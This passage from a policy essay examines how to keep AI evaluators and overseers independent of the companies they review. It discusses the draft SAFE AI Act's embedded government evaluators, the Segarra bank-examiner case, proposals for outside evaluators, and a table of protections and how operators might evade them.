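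Laux's approach answers the complaint that protecting overseers means trusting them blindly. A reviewer whom the operator can't dismiss still has to explain her decisions, can't decide alone, and will eventually leave. But if the operator demands the reasons, sets her term and chooses her colleagues, each principle gives it more power over her. Laux's own logic suggests distrusting an operator that profits from approvals at least as much as the reviewer it hires. However, the six principles are an argument about design, and nobody has tested them with anything like the Gujarat experiment.

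### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The draft US SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would take the choice of overseer away from AI companies. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including company staff, uses them, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

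The bill is far from becoming law. Three members of the House of Representatives, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends in early January, so the next one will almost certainly have to pass it. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately.

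*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which makes a similar proposal, notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. An evaluator inside a company can see how it uses a model long before the public can. Martino Lena (2026) warns in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that access isn't enough, because the companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. An evaluator who could only check a model against its developer's own standard would be in a weak position, so the SAFE AI Act's government standards matter as much as its evaluators.

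The company couldn't fire these evaluators, but the government could. The case of Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner, shows how this might happen. She worked inside Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised it. She concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, about seven months after hiring her, citing her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, so no court decided whose account was right. If hers was, her own employer removed her over the finding, and Goldman didn't need the power to replace her.

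An AI evaluator would also depend on people with political interests. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and under a different draft bill, described in the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the secretary would also appoint CAISI's director. An administration could press the evaluators to pass a model it wanted released before a rival country's, or to fail a model from a company it disliked. Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the evaluators test the models but the secretary decides whether to block them, so a model could be released even if an evaluator found a danger and refused to change her report.

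The main alternative is to use outside organisations. The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent bodies to verify that models are safe. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter asking AI companies to host several evaluation organisations at once. Under its conditions, the companies would not own these organisations, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings, and the evaluators would be free to publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also from September, recommends access like an employee's, continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

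Several evaluators are harder to pressure than one, and a public report is hard to withdraw. But the company may still choose the evaluators, which lets it replace them. For example, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading AI developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

Each approach could make up for the other's weaknesses. A government body could assign and pay outside evaluators for fixed terms, and the law could require the secretary to publish a reason whenever a model went ahead over the evaluators' objections. The evaluators would still depend on whoever appoints them, but an administration would have to publicly overrule several organisations rather than just one employee behind closed doors.

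### What each protection blocks

No single protection covers all four ways that replaceability can weaken a veto. An operator that meets resistance to one can try another, so how well a set of protections works depends on how many of the four it covers.

| Protection | What it mainly blocks | How an operator could still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal only with outside consent | Threat | Keep the overseer but send her nothing important |
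| Fixed terms without renewal | Threat | Wait for her to leave, or offer her a job afterwards |
| Assignment and pay by a third party | Threat, selection and opinion shopping | Control what she sees, or lobby the third party |
| Ban on resubmitting a refused item unchanged | Opinion shopping | Make a trivial change |
| Two independent approvals | Selection and opinion shopping | Choose both reviewers, or ask a third |
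| Logged overrides with reasons | Bypass | Use stock phrases, or use the log to find strict reviewers |
| Appeal to an outside body | Threat and selection | Issue a fresh decision after losing |
| Outside control of automated limits | Bypass | Move the activity to where the limit doesn't apply |
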